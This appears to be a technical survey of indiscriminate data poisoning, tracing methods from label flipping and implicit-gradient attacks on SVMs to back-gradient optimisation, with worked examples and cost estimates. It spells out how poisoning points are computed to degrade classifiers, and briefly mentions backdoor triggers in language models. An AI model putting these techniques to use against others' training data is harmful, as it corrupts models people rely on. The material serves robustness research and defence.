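# Indiscriminate Data Poisoning: Why Degrading a Model's Overall Accuracy Is Costly, and the Approximations Proposed to Cut the Cost

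## What indiscriminate poisoning is and the two-level problem behind it

Indiscriminate data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters training examples so that the trained model makes more errors on ordinary inputs of every kind. Opportunities are common because developers gather data from sources they do not control. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes outsiders who leave corrupted files on the web for scrapers to collect, and others who send samples directly to a system that learns from its users, such as a chatbot. In one of its examples, the spam filter SpamBayes is trained on messages marked as spam that contain many words from legitimate mail, so it learns to associate those words with spam and gives legitimate mail higher spam scores.

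That attack needs little more than a word list. Neural networks are harder to damage this way. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) describes attacks that use only the training data, such as swapping labels, as weak and often unsuccessful against them. To cause a large drop in accuracy with a small number of examples, an attacker has to calculate those examples, which takes a lot of computation.

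### Training in brief

A classifier might label photographs of street signs as "stop" or "speed limit". The computer represents each photograph as a list of numbers, a few for each pixel. The model is a formula that uses these numbers and its own adjustable numbers, called *parameters*, to compute a probability for each label. A simple model may have a few hundred parameters, and a large network may have billions.

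The *loss* is a score for how wrong the model is. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. *Training* means searching for parameters that make the average loss over all the labelled photographs small. The search usually uses the *gradient*, a list of slopes, one per parameter, each of which measures how fast the loss rises when that parameter rises a little. The training program moves every parameter a small step against its slope, recomputes the gradient and repeats, often many thousands of times. One complete search is a training run.

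A low loss on the training photographs may only mean that the model has memorised them. Developers therefore measure the loss on a *validation set* of labelled examples that they don't use to adjust the parameters.

### Three kinds of poisoning

*Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a 2022 survey by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, divides data poisoning into indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor attacks and illustrates all three with a classifier of stop signs and speed-limit signs. One can picture each photograph as a dot on a sheet of paper, with most stop signs on one side, most speed-limit signs on the other, and the model's decision boundary as a line between them.

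- In **indiscriminate poisoning** the attacker inserts examples that rotate the line. Many ordinary stop signs now lie on the wrong side of it, and the classifier reads them as speed limits.
- In **targeted poisoning** the attacker picks one stop sign, say the one at a particular junction, and bends the line just enough to put that sign on the wrong side. Overall accuracy holds.
- In **backdoor poisoning** the attacker pastes a trigger, perhaps a small yellow square, onto some training photographs and labels them "speed limit". The model reads clean signs correctly and answers "speed limit" for any stop sign that carries the square. The attacker must therefore tamper with inputs after training as well.

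*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists "untargeted", "indiscriminate" and "availability" attack as names for the same thing. The last comes from computer security, where an attack on availability keeps legitimate users from a service. Poisoning researchers also use the term *denial of service*, by which they mean making a model too inaccurate to be useful, rather than flooding or crashing a server. The error rate that makes a model useless depends on the application, so a sign reader that gets one photograph in ten wrong may be tolerable for a holiday album even though it is useless in a car.

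Two related attacks also make a model less useful. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) introduced sponge poisoning in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*. It makes a network run more slowly and use more energy on every input, while its answers stay accurate. Attacks that use a trigger to make a language model print nonsense are backdoors, since the model's output is normal until the trigger appears.

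Indiscriminate poisoning is also easier to notice than other kinds, because anyone with clean validation data can see that accuracy has fallen. In their survey, Cinà and colleagues therefore consider the attack unworkable where a customer hires an outside firm to train a model and checks the result on delivery. In the realistic setting, the victim runs the training on data from elsewhere. The victim may well notice that the model is poor, but the low accuracy alone does not identify the examples responsible.

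### The two-level problem

Let $D_{tr}$ be the clean training data, $D_p$ the poisoning points, and $D_{val}$ a clean validation set in the attacker's hands. Write $w$ for the model's parameters and $L(D, w)$ for the loss of a model with parameters $w$ on the data $D$. The attacker's task is then

$$\max_{D_p}\; L(D_{val}, w^*) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w^* \in \arg\min_{w}\; L(D_{tr}\cup D_p,\, w).$$

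The right-hand part is the *inner problem*, which is ordinary training. The symbol $\cup$ joins the clean and poisoned data into one set, "arg min" means the parameters that minimize the loss, and $w^*$ is the victim's trained model. The left-hand part is the *outer problem*, which is to choose, from all the poisoning points the attacker could insert, those that make the trained model do worst on clean validation data. Mathematicians call such a nested pair a *bilevel problem*. In practice, the training loss often includes a penalty on large parameters that the validation loss lacks, but this doesn't change the structure.

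Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, showed that the formula covers the earlier attacks on two-class models and extended it to models with many classes. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) still uses it as a test case for a general-purpose solver, taking it from Lu and colleagues in nearly the same notation. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) points out that the formula also describes a targeted attack if the attacker replaces the representative validation set with the few inputs that matter.

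Lu and colleagues read the formula as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader moves first and a follower then makes the best available reply. The attacker leads by fixing $D_p$, and the victim follows by training. The attacker has to raise the loss on $D_{val}$, but the victim's training tends to lower it. Training reduces the loss on the clean data $D_{tr}$, which makes up most of the training set, and because $D_{val}$ comes from the same source, a better fit to $D_{tr}$ usually lowers the validation loss too.

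The poison affects the outer loss $L(D_{val}, w^*)$ only by changing the trained parameters $w^*$. With $w^*$ held fixed, the slope of the validation loss with respect to a pixel of a poisoning point is zero. The useful slope, the *outer gradient*, measures how much the validation loss would change if the attacker brightened that pixel slightly and the victim trained again.

A toy case shows what is hard here and what is merely laborious. Let the model be a single number $w$, which training sets to the average of the data (the value with the smallest mean squared distance from them). Suppose the clean training and validation data both average zero, and the attacker adds points that all have the value $v$, in a quantity equal to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clean training data. Then

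$$w^* = \frac{\varepsilon v}{1+\varepsilon},$$

and the validation loss rises by the square of $w^*$. If $\varepsilon$ is 3% and no value above 10 may enter the data, the best attack sets $v = 10$ and moves $w^*$ to about 0.29. One line of algebra solves the inner problem, so the attack costs nothing to compute. But no amount of computing will move $w^*$ beyond 0.29, because the clean data hold it there.

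A neural network has no such formula for $w^*$, so the attacker can find it only by training. If an attack on a network does little damage, there are therefore two possible reasons, which are easy to confuse. The attacker may have lacked the computing power to search well, or the network may be like the average in the toy case, with no very damaging poison to find at that poisoning fraction.

### What the attacker knows and controls

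How much damage an attacker can do under the formula depends on the *threat model*, the assumptions about the attacker, including what the attacker knows. Lu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of attacker: those who know everything, including the test data; those who know the training data, the model and the training procedure; and those who know only the training data. An attacker who lacks some of this knowledge can train a *surrogate model*, a substitute for the target, on similar data or with a different learning algorithm, then compute the poison against the surrogate and hope that it also harms the target.

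The second assumption concerns what the attacker may do to the data. To add points, the attacker only needs access to a source from which the victim collects data. Altering existing points is a stronger power, which Lu and colleagues consider less realistic because it implies a breach of the victim's database. It better suits an owner of images who perturbs all of them before publication so that nobody can train a good model on them, which researchers call making "unlearnable examples". This difference matters when comparing results, because an owner can perturb the whole dataset, whereas an attacker who only adds points always leaves the clean data intact beside the poison. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) uses an intermediate case, in which the attacker keeps real data points and shifts only their recorded responses, within a total budget.

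Attacks also differ in what they assume about labels. Some let the attacker assign any label to a poisoning point. In a clean-label attack, the label must still look right to a human inspector, so the attacker makes small changes to the image instead. The poisoned data must also stay within valid values, since a pixel cannot be darker than black.

The *poisoning fraction* measures the attacker's budget. In this report it means the number of poisoning points divided by the number of clean training examples, as Lu and colleagues define it. Others divide by the combined total. Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021), in *The Hammer and the Nut*, add 75 points to 300 clean images and call this 20%, but it is 25% by the definition used here. The difference hardly matters at small fractions. For example, adding 60 points to 1,000 clean ones gives 6% by this report's definition and 5.7% by the other.

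Few real attackers know the victim's data, model and training procedure in full, but researchers assume they do in order to measure how robust a model is. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, says the main reason to analyse full-knowledge attacks is to test a system against the worst adversary and help evaluate defences. Muñoz-González and colleagues say that this setting yields upper bounds on the harm a system may suffer. That is correct if the attacker actually solves the bilevel problem. An approximate solver may miss the most damaging poison, so the harm it achieves is a lower bound on the worst case, and a weak result from it is poor evidence of safety. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) similarly criticises earlier work for computing an attack without a certificate of global optimality, meaning a proof that no better attack exists.

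Experimenters measure the attack's final effect on a third set of clean examples, the *test set*. The attacker has tuned the poison to $D_{val}$, so the loss on $D_{val}$ is a biased estimate of the attack's effect on new inputs.

### What a direct attack costs

An attacker could find the outer gradient by changing each pixel of a poisoning image slightly and retraining the model each time. An image of a handwritten digit in the standard MNIST collection has 784 pixels, so this would take 784 training runs for one small improvement to one poisoning point. Calculus gives all 784 slopes at once, but it requires a separate computation whose exact version involves the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss.

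With the slopes available, the standard procedure, as Muñoz-González and colleagues set it out, is a loop:

1. Train the model on the clean data together with the current poisoning point.
2. Compute the outer gradient for that point.
3. Move the point a little in the direction that raises the validation loss, and push any value that has left the permitted range back into it.
4. Return to the first step, and stop when the gain becomes negligible.

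To place many points, the attacker treats them one at a time and holds the others fixed. Since the best position for one point depends on where the others are, it pays to go over the whole set several times. Counting the work gives

$$\text{cost} = \text{points}\times\text{passes}\times\text{update steps}\times(\text{one training run}+\text{one outer gradient}).$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that a victim has 10,000 clean images and the attacker can add 3%, or 300 points. The attacker makes two passes over these points, updating each point 20 times per pass, and each update requires a four-minute training run and one minute to compute the outer gradient. That is 300 × 2 × 20 = 12,000 updates at five minutes each, which takes 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, to degrade a model that the victim trains in four minutes. If the victim collects ten times as many images, the attacker must place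 ten times as many points to keep the same fraction. If training and the outer gradient also each take ten times as long, the total time grows a hundredfold, to more than eleven years.

Attack times vary a good deal with the model. In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà and colleagues ran an existing bilevel attack on logistic regression, a linear classifier, with 300 training images of horses and ships. Making 75 poisoning points took about 17,800 seconds (almost five hours), or four minutes per point. A comparable attack on a support vector machine, another linear classifier, took about 79 seconds on the same pair of classes. They attribute the heavy computation in such methods to retraining the model many times. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) says this computational burden is why heuristic attacks, which skip the bilevel problem and place points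 by a rule of thumb, have become appealing.

Each later method aims to reduce a factor in the formula. Back-gradient optimisation stops training early and computes the outer gradient from the shortened run. Linear approximations estimate how the model would respond instead of retraining it. A generator, a network trained to output poison, produces additional points with almost no extra computation, so the first factor no longer multiplies the rest. Work on complete training runs tries to make an accurate outer gradient practical to compute, even for large networks. The earliest attacks kept every factor in place, which was feasible because their models were small and their training sets had a few hundred examples.

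## 2011 to 2016: exact gradients for small convex models

*Label flipping*, the indiscriminate attack that takes the least computation, avoids the bilevel problem. The attacker leaves the inputs alone and changes some of their labels, for example by marking legitimate emails as spam. Picking the emails at random requires no training run and hardly any computation. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov studied such attacks in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (2011) and showed that an attacker who controls some of the training data can subvert a support vector machine (SVM). An SVM separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. The boundary is straight with a *linear kernel* and can bend around clusters of examples with an *RBF kernel*.

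Random label flips still serve as a baseline. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) replaced some training labels with random wrong ones in two collections of small greyscale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). They trained each model on 8,000 images and tested it on 2,000. One model was a random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees. The table shows test accuracy in per cent for each share of flipped labels.

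| Dataset | Model | No flips | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 90.05 | 87.65 | 85.90 | 83.00 |
| MNIST | Linear SVM | 84.00 | 81.25 | 80.45 | 79.05 |
| MNIST | Random forest | 94.75 | 94.20 | 94.40 | 94.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Logistic regression | 82.95 | 81.05 | 79.75 | 77.95 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Linear SVM | 76.65 | 71.50 | 70.05 | 70.65 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Random forest | 84.55 | 83.85 | 83.95 | 84.35 |

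With 20% of the training labels flipped, logistic regression lost seven points of accuracy on MNIST, while the random forest lost less than one. A likely reason is that each tree trains on a different random sample of the data, so a wrong label affects only some of the trees and the others outvote them. Khan and Abusaqer used a single random seed and 2,000 test images, so a difference of less than a point could easily be due to chance. Chance probably explains why the linear SVM did slightly better on Fashion-MNIST with 20% of the labels flipped than with 10%.

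### Choosing which labels to flip

Random flips are weak partly because they pull the decision boundary in different directions. An attacker with the same budget could instead look for the set of flips that does the most damage together. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, wrote this search as a bilevel problem, in which the outer problem chooses the labels and the inner one trains the SVM. Each flip changes the classifier, and therefore how much damage every other flip does, so picking the most promising flips one at a time does not solve the problem. In principle, the attacker has to train a model for every combination. Xiao and colleagues tried this for 20 flips among 300 training examples, which allows more than 7 × 10³⁰ combinations, and stopped the program after a month on a 12-core workstation.

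Their practical method, ALFA, replaces the contest between attacker and victim with a single minimisation. It looks for a flipped dataset that the original classifier fits badly and the retrained classifier fits well. The retrained classifier then has a low loss on the false labels and, with luck, a high loss on the true ones. The search runs as follows:

1. Allow each label to be partly flipped, by any amount between 0 and 1, so that the problem becomes continuous.
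2. Hold the flips fixed and train the SVM on the partly flipped data.
3. Hold the SVM fixed and spend the flipping budget on the labels where it lowers the objective most.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the values settle, usually after 5 to 10 rounds, then flip outright the labels with the largest values.

For 300 examples this took about three seconds. On synthetic data with 100 training examples, 20 random flips hardly changed the error of the SVMs. With 20 flips from ALFA, the error of an RBF-kernel SVM rose from 3.2% to 32.4% on one pattern and from 5.1% to 40.8% on another. Xiao and colleagues also ran ALFA against an SVM with the defence from the 2011 label-noise paper, a correction to the table of similarities between training examples. The defended SVM withstood random flips, but ALFA still badly degraded its performance.

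They then counted how many flips each strategy needed on ten real datasets to raise the error to 50%, the same as guessing between two equally common classes. With 200 training examples and the RBF kernel, ALFA needed to flip between 2.2% and 22.3% of the labels, fewer than any rival strategy on all ten datasets. With the linear kernel it needed between 17.3% and 44.2%, and its advantage mostly disappeared. On four of the ten datasets, a rule of thumb that flips the examples farthest from the original boundary needed fewer flips. ALFA therefore did not find the best flips on those four, and because the exhaustive search never finished, it is unknown how close its other results were to the optimum.

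The RBF results also depend on the size of the training set. On nine of the ten datasets, the share of labels that ALFA had to flip rose as the training set grew from 100 to 300 examples. On "seismic", it rose from 4.3% to 9.6%. Results from a few hundred examples may therefore make RBF models look more fragile than they would be with a realistic amount of data.

### What NP-hardness settles

Xiao and colleagues gave up on the exact answer because even the simplest linear bilevel problems are NP-hard, and so is integer programming, the general problem of optimising over yes-or-no choices such as whether to flip a label. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for all its instances would also give fast methods for a very large class of other problems, many of which have no known fast method despite decades of search. A method is "fast" in this sense if its running time grows no faster than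 some fixed power of the problem's size. *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization* (Mehra and Hamm, 2019) cites a similar result from 1991, that bilevel problems are NP-hard even when the outer objective is linear and the inner one quadratic.

Later papers, including the survey by Cinà and colleagues, cite the 2012 paper for the claim that finding the best label flips is NP-hard. The 2012 paper places label flipping in two families of problems that are hard in general, but it does not prove that label flipping is one of the hard problems in them. Such families can also include easy problems. For example, the attack on an average in the previous section is also a bilevel problem, and one line of algebra solves it.

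Even a proof that label flipping itself is NP-hard would not settle how hard it is in practice. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so the proof would imply only that no fast method finds the best flips for every possible dataset (assuming, as most computer scientists do, that NP-hard problems have no fast methods). The datasets that defeat a method may be contrived ones that encode a logical puzzle in their labels and look nothing like photographs of digits. An attacker who wants a useless model can also settle for flips that are nearly as good as the best, and showing that those are hard to find would need a separate proof. Typical poisoning problems may still be hard, but only experiments can show how hard, and the experiments need some independent idea of the optimum, which is usually missing.

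### The implicit gradient

Labels can only be flipped or left alone, but an input's features, such as a pixel's brightness, can change by small amounts. An attacker can therefore use calculus to find a direction in which to move a poisoning point. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov did this for SVMs in 2012, and the same approach worked for several other models over the next few years.

Let $F(x_c, w)$ be the training loss on the clean data together with one poisoning point $x_c$, whose label stays fixed, and let $V(w)$ be the validation loss. Training ends at parameters $w^*$ where every slope of the training loss is zero:

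$$\nabla_w F(x_c, w^*) = 0.$$

The victim retrains wherever the attacker puts $x_c$, so this equation holds before and after the attacker moves the point. A small move disturbs the slopes at the old parameters, and retraining shifts the parameters by just enough to bring the slopes back to zero. Differentiating the equation with respect to $x_c$ expresses this balance:

$$M + H\,\frac{dw^*}{dx_c} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{dw^*}{dx_c} = -H^{-1}M.$$

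The matrix $M$ measures how much each slope of the training loss changes when a feature of the poisoning point changes and the parameters stay put. $H$ is the Hessian, which measures how much each slope changes when a parameter changes. The last step is the chain rule. The attacker multiplies the shift in the parameters by the effect of the parameters on the validation loss:

$$\frac{dV}{dx_c} = \left(\frac{dw^*}{dx_c}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_w V = -M^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_w V.$$

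(The symbol $\top$ means that a matrix's rows and columns are swapped, which makes the shapes match.) This is the *implicit gradient*, so called because it uses a condition that $w^*$ satisfies rather than a formula for $w^*$. It gives the exact outer gradient after a single training run.

A model with one parameter shows all the steps. Let the model predict $y = wx$, and let the loss be half the sum of squared errors. The clean training points are (1, 1) and (2, 2), which $w = 1$ fits perfectly. The attacker adds the point (1, −1) and may change its input $x_c$ but not its label. The validation set is the single point (1, 1).

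- **Train.** The slope of the training loss is $(5 + x_c^2)\,w - 5 + x_c$. At $x_c = 1$ this is $6w - 4$, which is zero at $w^* = 0.667$. The poison has already pulled $w$ down from 1.
- **Find the Hessian.** The slope rises by 6 for each unit of $w$, so $H = 6$.
- **Find the disturbance.** With $w$ fixed, the derivative of the slope with respect to $x_c$ is $2wx_c + 1$, so $M = 2.333$.
- **Solve for the shift.** $dw^*/dx_c = -2.333/6 = -0.389$.
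- **Apply the chain rule.** The slope of the validation loss with respect to $w$ is $0.667 - 1 = -0.333$, so the outer gradient is $(-0.333)\times(-0.389) = +0.130$.

The gradient is positive, so the attacker should increase $x_c$. Retraining with $x_c = 1.01$ gives a best $w$ of 0.6628, which is 0.0039 lower than before, as the formula predicts.

This example is small enough to work out where the climb ends. Starting from $x_c = 1$, the attacker reaches the best position, about 10.48, where $w^*$ is −0.05 and the validation loss is 0.549. Starting from $x_c = -0.3$, the climb stops at −0.48 with a validation loss of 0.001, about 480 times smaller. The gradient is zero there, and small moves in either direction make the attack worse. An exact gradient therefore doesn't guarantee a good attack, because the outer problem can have several peaks even when the inner problem is as simple as fitting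 a line. The clean data also limit the attack, as they did for the average in the previous section, and no value of $x_c$ pushes $w^*$ below −0.05.

### The 2012 attack on support vector machines

The derivation does not apply directly to an SVM, because the SVM's loss has kinks. The loss is zero for examples beyond the margin on the correct side and rises in a straight line for all others. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, handled this by sorting the training examples into three groups: those exactly on the margin, those on the wrong side of it, and those beyond it on the correct side, which have no effect on the boundary. If the poisoning point moves so little that no example changes group, the conditions for an optimal SVM become a set of linear equations, and solving them gives the shift in the boundary.

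The matrix to invert has one row for each example on the margin, plus one for the boundary's offset. With 100 training images, it has at most about 100 rows, regardless of how many pixels each image has. The gradient formula also depends on the poisoning point only through the kernel, the SVM's measure of similarity between two examples. The attacker can therefore compute changes to the pixels themselves even when the kernel produces a curved boundary.

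Biggio and colleagues started from a copy of a training example with its label flipped, then moved the point in many tiny steps of fixed size, since a larger step might push an example into another group and invalidate the gradient. After each step they updated the SVM with an incremental method that starts from the earlier solution, which takes less computation than training from scratch. The starting point must not be too close to the boundary of its false label's class, because a point that ends up outside the margin on that label's side no longer affects the SVM, and the attack stops making progress.

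They first tried this on synthetic data with 25 training points per class. The data was two-dimensional, so they could train an SVM for every possible position of the poisoning point and map the resulting error. Following the gradient led to a reasonably good peak on the map with both kernels. With the linear kernel the loss kept rising as the point moved away from the data, so they confined the point to a box, and it ended in a corner.

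The main experiment used pairs of MNIST digits: 7 against 1, 9 against 8, and 4 against 0. For each pair, a linear SVM was trained on 100 images, the attack was computed on 500 validation images, and the error was measured on the MNIST test images of those digits. The attacker knew the training set and added one image. In the runs shown, this image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Each run began with a plain label flip, and the gradient steps then raised the error well above what the flip alone caused. The optimised images looked like blends of the two digits. For example, the bottom of a 7 straightened until it resembled a 1.

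The damage is large for a poisoning fraction of 1% (one image in a hundred), but the figures come from example runs rather than an average. In a further experiment, Biggio and colleagues added more poisoning points and averaged over random choices of training and validation images. The error rose steadily with the number of points but varied a good deal between runs, which they attributed to the small datasets. A hundred images only loosely constrain a boundary in 784 dimensions, so one bad image can move it a long way. The same image would probably do far less damage among 10,000 others, but the experiment did not test this.

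They also pointed out that an attacker may not control the labels. A spammer can send any message, but the recipients decide whether to mark it as spam. The method also produces a list of feature values, which is simple to turn into a real image but can be difficult to turn into a real email or program.

### Other convex models

*Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* (Xiao, Biggio and Brown, 2018), a 2015 conference paper that went online in 2018, extended the attack to methods that choose which features a model uses. One of these, LASSO, is a linear regression with a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero, and it selects the features whose weights are not zero. The paper also covers ridge regression and the elastic net, which use related penalties. On a malware-detection task, fewer than 5% poisoned samples made LASSO's choice of features almost random. This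 harm is different from a higher error rate, because an analyst who relied on the selected features to understand the malware would be misled even if the classifier still worked tolerably.

Mei and Zhu, also in 2015, considered a more powerful attacker. As Cinà and colleagues describe it, this attacker slightly changes the whole training set and can thereby decide how much each feature counts in the model's predictions. Mei and Zhu's method also replaced the inner problem with its optimality conditions.

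All these models have *convex* training losses. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so any parameters at which every slope is zero minimize it. The derivation depends on this because it treats zero slopes as proof that the victim has finished training. A neural network's loss also has zero slopes at points where training would not end. It usually has many different minima too, and the one the victim reaches depends on the random starting parameters. Mehra and Hamm note that for general bilevel problems, replacing the inner problem with the zero-slope condition changes the problem. The formula also needs an invertible Hessian, which a large network may not have.

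### Why the cost grows so fast

Convexity aside, the Hessian is too big to store and invert for all but small models. A model with $p$ parameters has a Hessian with $p^2$ entries, and inverting it takes time proportional to $p^3$. A logistic regression that distinguishes two MNIST digits has 785 parameters, so its Hessian takes up about 2.5 megabytes in 32-bit numbers. For a network with 450,000 parameters, which is small by current standards, the Hessian takes up about 810 gigabytes. Inverting it takes on the order of 9 × 10¹⁶ operations, or two and a half hours on a machine that performs ten trillion per second. The attacker has to repeat the inversion every time a poisoning point moves.

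The inversion adds to the computation in the previous section's formula, where the attacker retrains the model at every step and treats the points one at a time. Biggio and colleagues suggested, as future work, moving all the points together.

Muñoz-González and colleagues describe a remedy for the size of the Hessian, which others had already used in related problems. The attacker doesn't need the inverse itself, only its product with one list of numbers, the slopes $\nabla_w V$ of the validation loss. This product is the solution $v$ of the linear system

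$$H v = \nabla_w V,$$

and the outer gradient is then $-M^\top v$. In the one-parameter example, $6v = -0.333$ gives $v = -0.056$, and multiplying by −2.333 gives 0.130 as before. The order of the calculation matters for larger models. Computing $dw^*/dx_c$ first would take 784 linear systems for an MNIST image, one per pixel, whereas this order takes a single system.

The *conjugate gradient method* solves such a system using only products of $H$ with vectors, so it doesn't need the individual entries of $H$. It starts with a guess for $v$, then repeatedly computes $Hv$, compares the result with $\nabla_w V$ and corrects the guess. It chooses the direction of each correction so as not to undo the earlier ones. With exact arithmetic it would reach the solution after at most $p$ corrections, and in practice one can often stop much sooner.

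Each correction needs one *Hessian-vector product*, the result of multiplying $H$ by a list of $p$ numbers $z$. There is a way to compute it from gradients alone:

$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla_w F(x_c,\, w^* + hz) - \nabla_w F(x_c,\, w^*)}{h},$$

where $h$ is a small number. The attacker shifts the parameters slightly in the direction $z$, recomputes the training gradient and measures how much it has changed. In the example, raising $w$ from 0.667 to 0.677 raises the slope of the training loss from 0 to 0.06, and dividing by 0.01 gives the Hessian of 6. The same trick gives the product with $M$. For the network with 450,000 parameters, the attacker now stores a few lists of 1.8 megabytes each instead of a table of 810 gigabytes. In Mehra and Hamm's comparison of bilevel methods, those that solve the linear system approximately need memory in proportion to the size of the poison plus the number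 of parameters, and time in proportion to the number of steps.

This makes the outer gradient practical to compute, but the attacker must still train the model first. The derivation assumes that every slope of the training loss is zero, so the formula is wrong if the attacker stops training early. In the one-parameter example, stopping at $w = 0.8$ instead of 0.667 gives 0.087 instead of 0.130, a third too small. Stopping at $w = 1.1$ gives −0.053, which has the wrong sign, so the attacker moves the poisoning point in the direction that helps the victim. Muñoz-González and colleagues warn that the gradient may be too imprecise when the threshold for stopping is loose. The attacker can train for longer if the model is convex and has a few hundred parameters. Muñoz-González and colleagues thought this would take too much computation for neural networks, so in 2017 they instead computed the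 gradient of a training run that stops early.

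## 2017: back-gradient optimisation and the first attack on a whole neural network

The implicit gradient is inaccurate after a short training run because its formula assumes the model has finished training. Domke (2012), in *Generic Methods for Optimization-Based Modeling*, met the same problem with models that clean noisy photographs. Such a model searches for the cleaned image by lowering a score step by step, and this search is the inner problem. Domke stopped the search after a fixed number of steps and defined the loss on the resulting image. Because each step is a differentiable formula, the chain rule gives the exact gradient of this loss.

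Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, used the idea to tune *hyperparameters*, the settings that a developer chooses before training, such as the step size. They pointed out that the training data are also such a setting. Starting from ten blank images labelled 0 to 9, they adjusted every pixel so that a model trained on these images would do well on 10,000 validation images from MNIST. Muñoz-González and colleagues instead adjusted the data to make the trained model do badly. The technique is called *back-gradient optimisation* because it computes the gradient by going back through the training run.

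### Differentiating a short training run

In the one-parameter model from the previous section, the slope of the training loss is $6w - 4$ when the poisoning point has $x_c = 1$. Suppose the attacker trains from $w = 0$ with a step size of 0.1:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - 0.1\,(6w_t - 4).$$

Let $d_t$ be the derivative of $w_t$ with respect to $x_c$. It starts at zero, because the initial parameter does not depend on the poison, and differentiating the update gives

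$$d_{t+1} = 0.4\,d_t - 0.1\,(2w_t + 1).$$

The first term is the poison's effect on earlier steps. Each new step keeps 40% of that effect, because the Hessian is 6 and $1 - 0.1 \times 6 = 0.4$. The second term is the poison's direct effect on the current step, where $2w_t + 1$ is the quantity $M$ from the implicit gradient.

| Training steps | $w$ | Derivative of $w$ with respect to $x_c$ |
|---|---|---|
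| 1 | 0.400 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 0.560 | −0.22 |
| 3 | 0.624 | −0.30 |
| 10 | 0.667 | −0.388 |
| Full training | 0.667 | −0.389 |

A second run with $x_c = 1.01$ confirms the third row. After three steps $w$ is 0.621, which is 0.003 lower than before.

Carrying the derivative forward like this is simple with one parameter and one input. For an MNIST image, it would mean storing 784 derivatives for each parameter, or about 1.4 gigabytes for a network with 450,000 parameters. It would also take about 784 times as long as a backward pass, according to a comparison in *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* (Shaban, Cheng and colleagues, 2018). The attacker only needs to know how the validation loss depends on each pixel, and a backward pass computes all 784 of those derivatives together.

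### The algorithm line by line

Let $\eta$ be the step size of the training run and $T$ its length. $M_t$ and $H_t$ are the matrices $M$ and $H$ of the previous section, computed at the parameters $w_t$. In the version that follows Domke's derivation, the **forward pass** is ordinary training, cut short:

1. Set the parameters to their starting values $w_0$.
2. Compute the gradient $g_t$ of the training loss on the clean data together with the poisoning point.
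3. Set $w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g_t$, and go back to line 2 until $T$ steps are complete.

The backward pass keeps two running lists. The first, $a$, measures how the final validation loss depends on the parameters at the current point in the run. The second, $b$, adds up the poison's effect on that loss through all the steps covered so far.

4. Set $a = \nabla_w V(w_T)$, the slopes of the validation loss at the end of the run, and set $b = 0$.
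5. Take the last training step, from $w_t$ to $w_{t+1}$, and replace $b$ with $b - \eta\, M_t^\top a$.
6. Replace $a$ with $a - \eta\, H_t\, a$.
7. Repeat lines 5 and 6 for the step before, and so on back to the first. The final $b$ is the outer gradient.

The **update** then moves the poison:

8. Add a small multiple of $b$ to $x_c$, within the permitted range.
9. Return to line 1, and stop when the validation loss no longer rises noticeably.

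In the example with $T = 3$, the backward pass starts with $a = 0.624 - 1 = -0.376$ and runs as follows.

| Step | $w_t$ | $M_t$ | $b$ afterwards | $a$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 0.56 | 2.12 | 0.080 | −0.150 |
| Second | 0.40 | 1.80 | 0.107 | −0.060 |
| First | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.113 | −0.024 |

The result, 0.113, is the final slope (−0.376) multiplied by the derivative from the forward calculation (−0.30). The gradient for the fully trained model was 0.130.

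Lines 5 and 6 need only Hessian-vector products, and the backward pass, like training, takes time proportional to $T$. Cinà and colleagues point out that the objective must be smooth enough to trace the gradient backwards. The method therefore suits models trained by gradient descent on a smooth loss, but not decision trees, because their splits are yes-or-no.

### What a short run gains and what it distorts

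The obvious gain is time, since the runs in the 2017 experiments on small models were only 60 to 200 steps long.

The other gain is that the back-gradient is the correct gradient of a quantity the attacker can measure, the validation loss after $T$ steps. When training is incomplete, the implicit formula doesn't give the correct gradient of any such quantity, though it can still be closer to the slope after full training. At $w = 0.624$ it gives 0.141, slightly closer to that slope of 0.130 than the back-gradient's 0.113. But because 0.141 is not the slope of the loss after three steps or after full training, following it is not guaranteed to raise either loss.

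To use the implicit gradient on a small problem with his image models, Domke first had to try eight tolerances to find the loosest one that still gave usable search directions. On a larger denoising problem, the implicit method was slow, and its errors sometimes rose when he added filters to the model. With truncated runs, he only had to choose the number of steps, and more steps gave better results but took more computation.

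Truncation means the attacker is poisoning a model the victim will never use. In the example, three steps give a gradient 13% smaller than it should be. Ten steps nearly remove the error, but a neural network may need thousands, and nobody knows in advance how many are enough.

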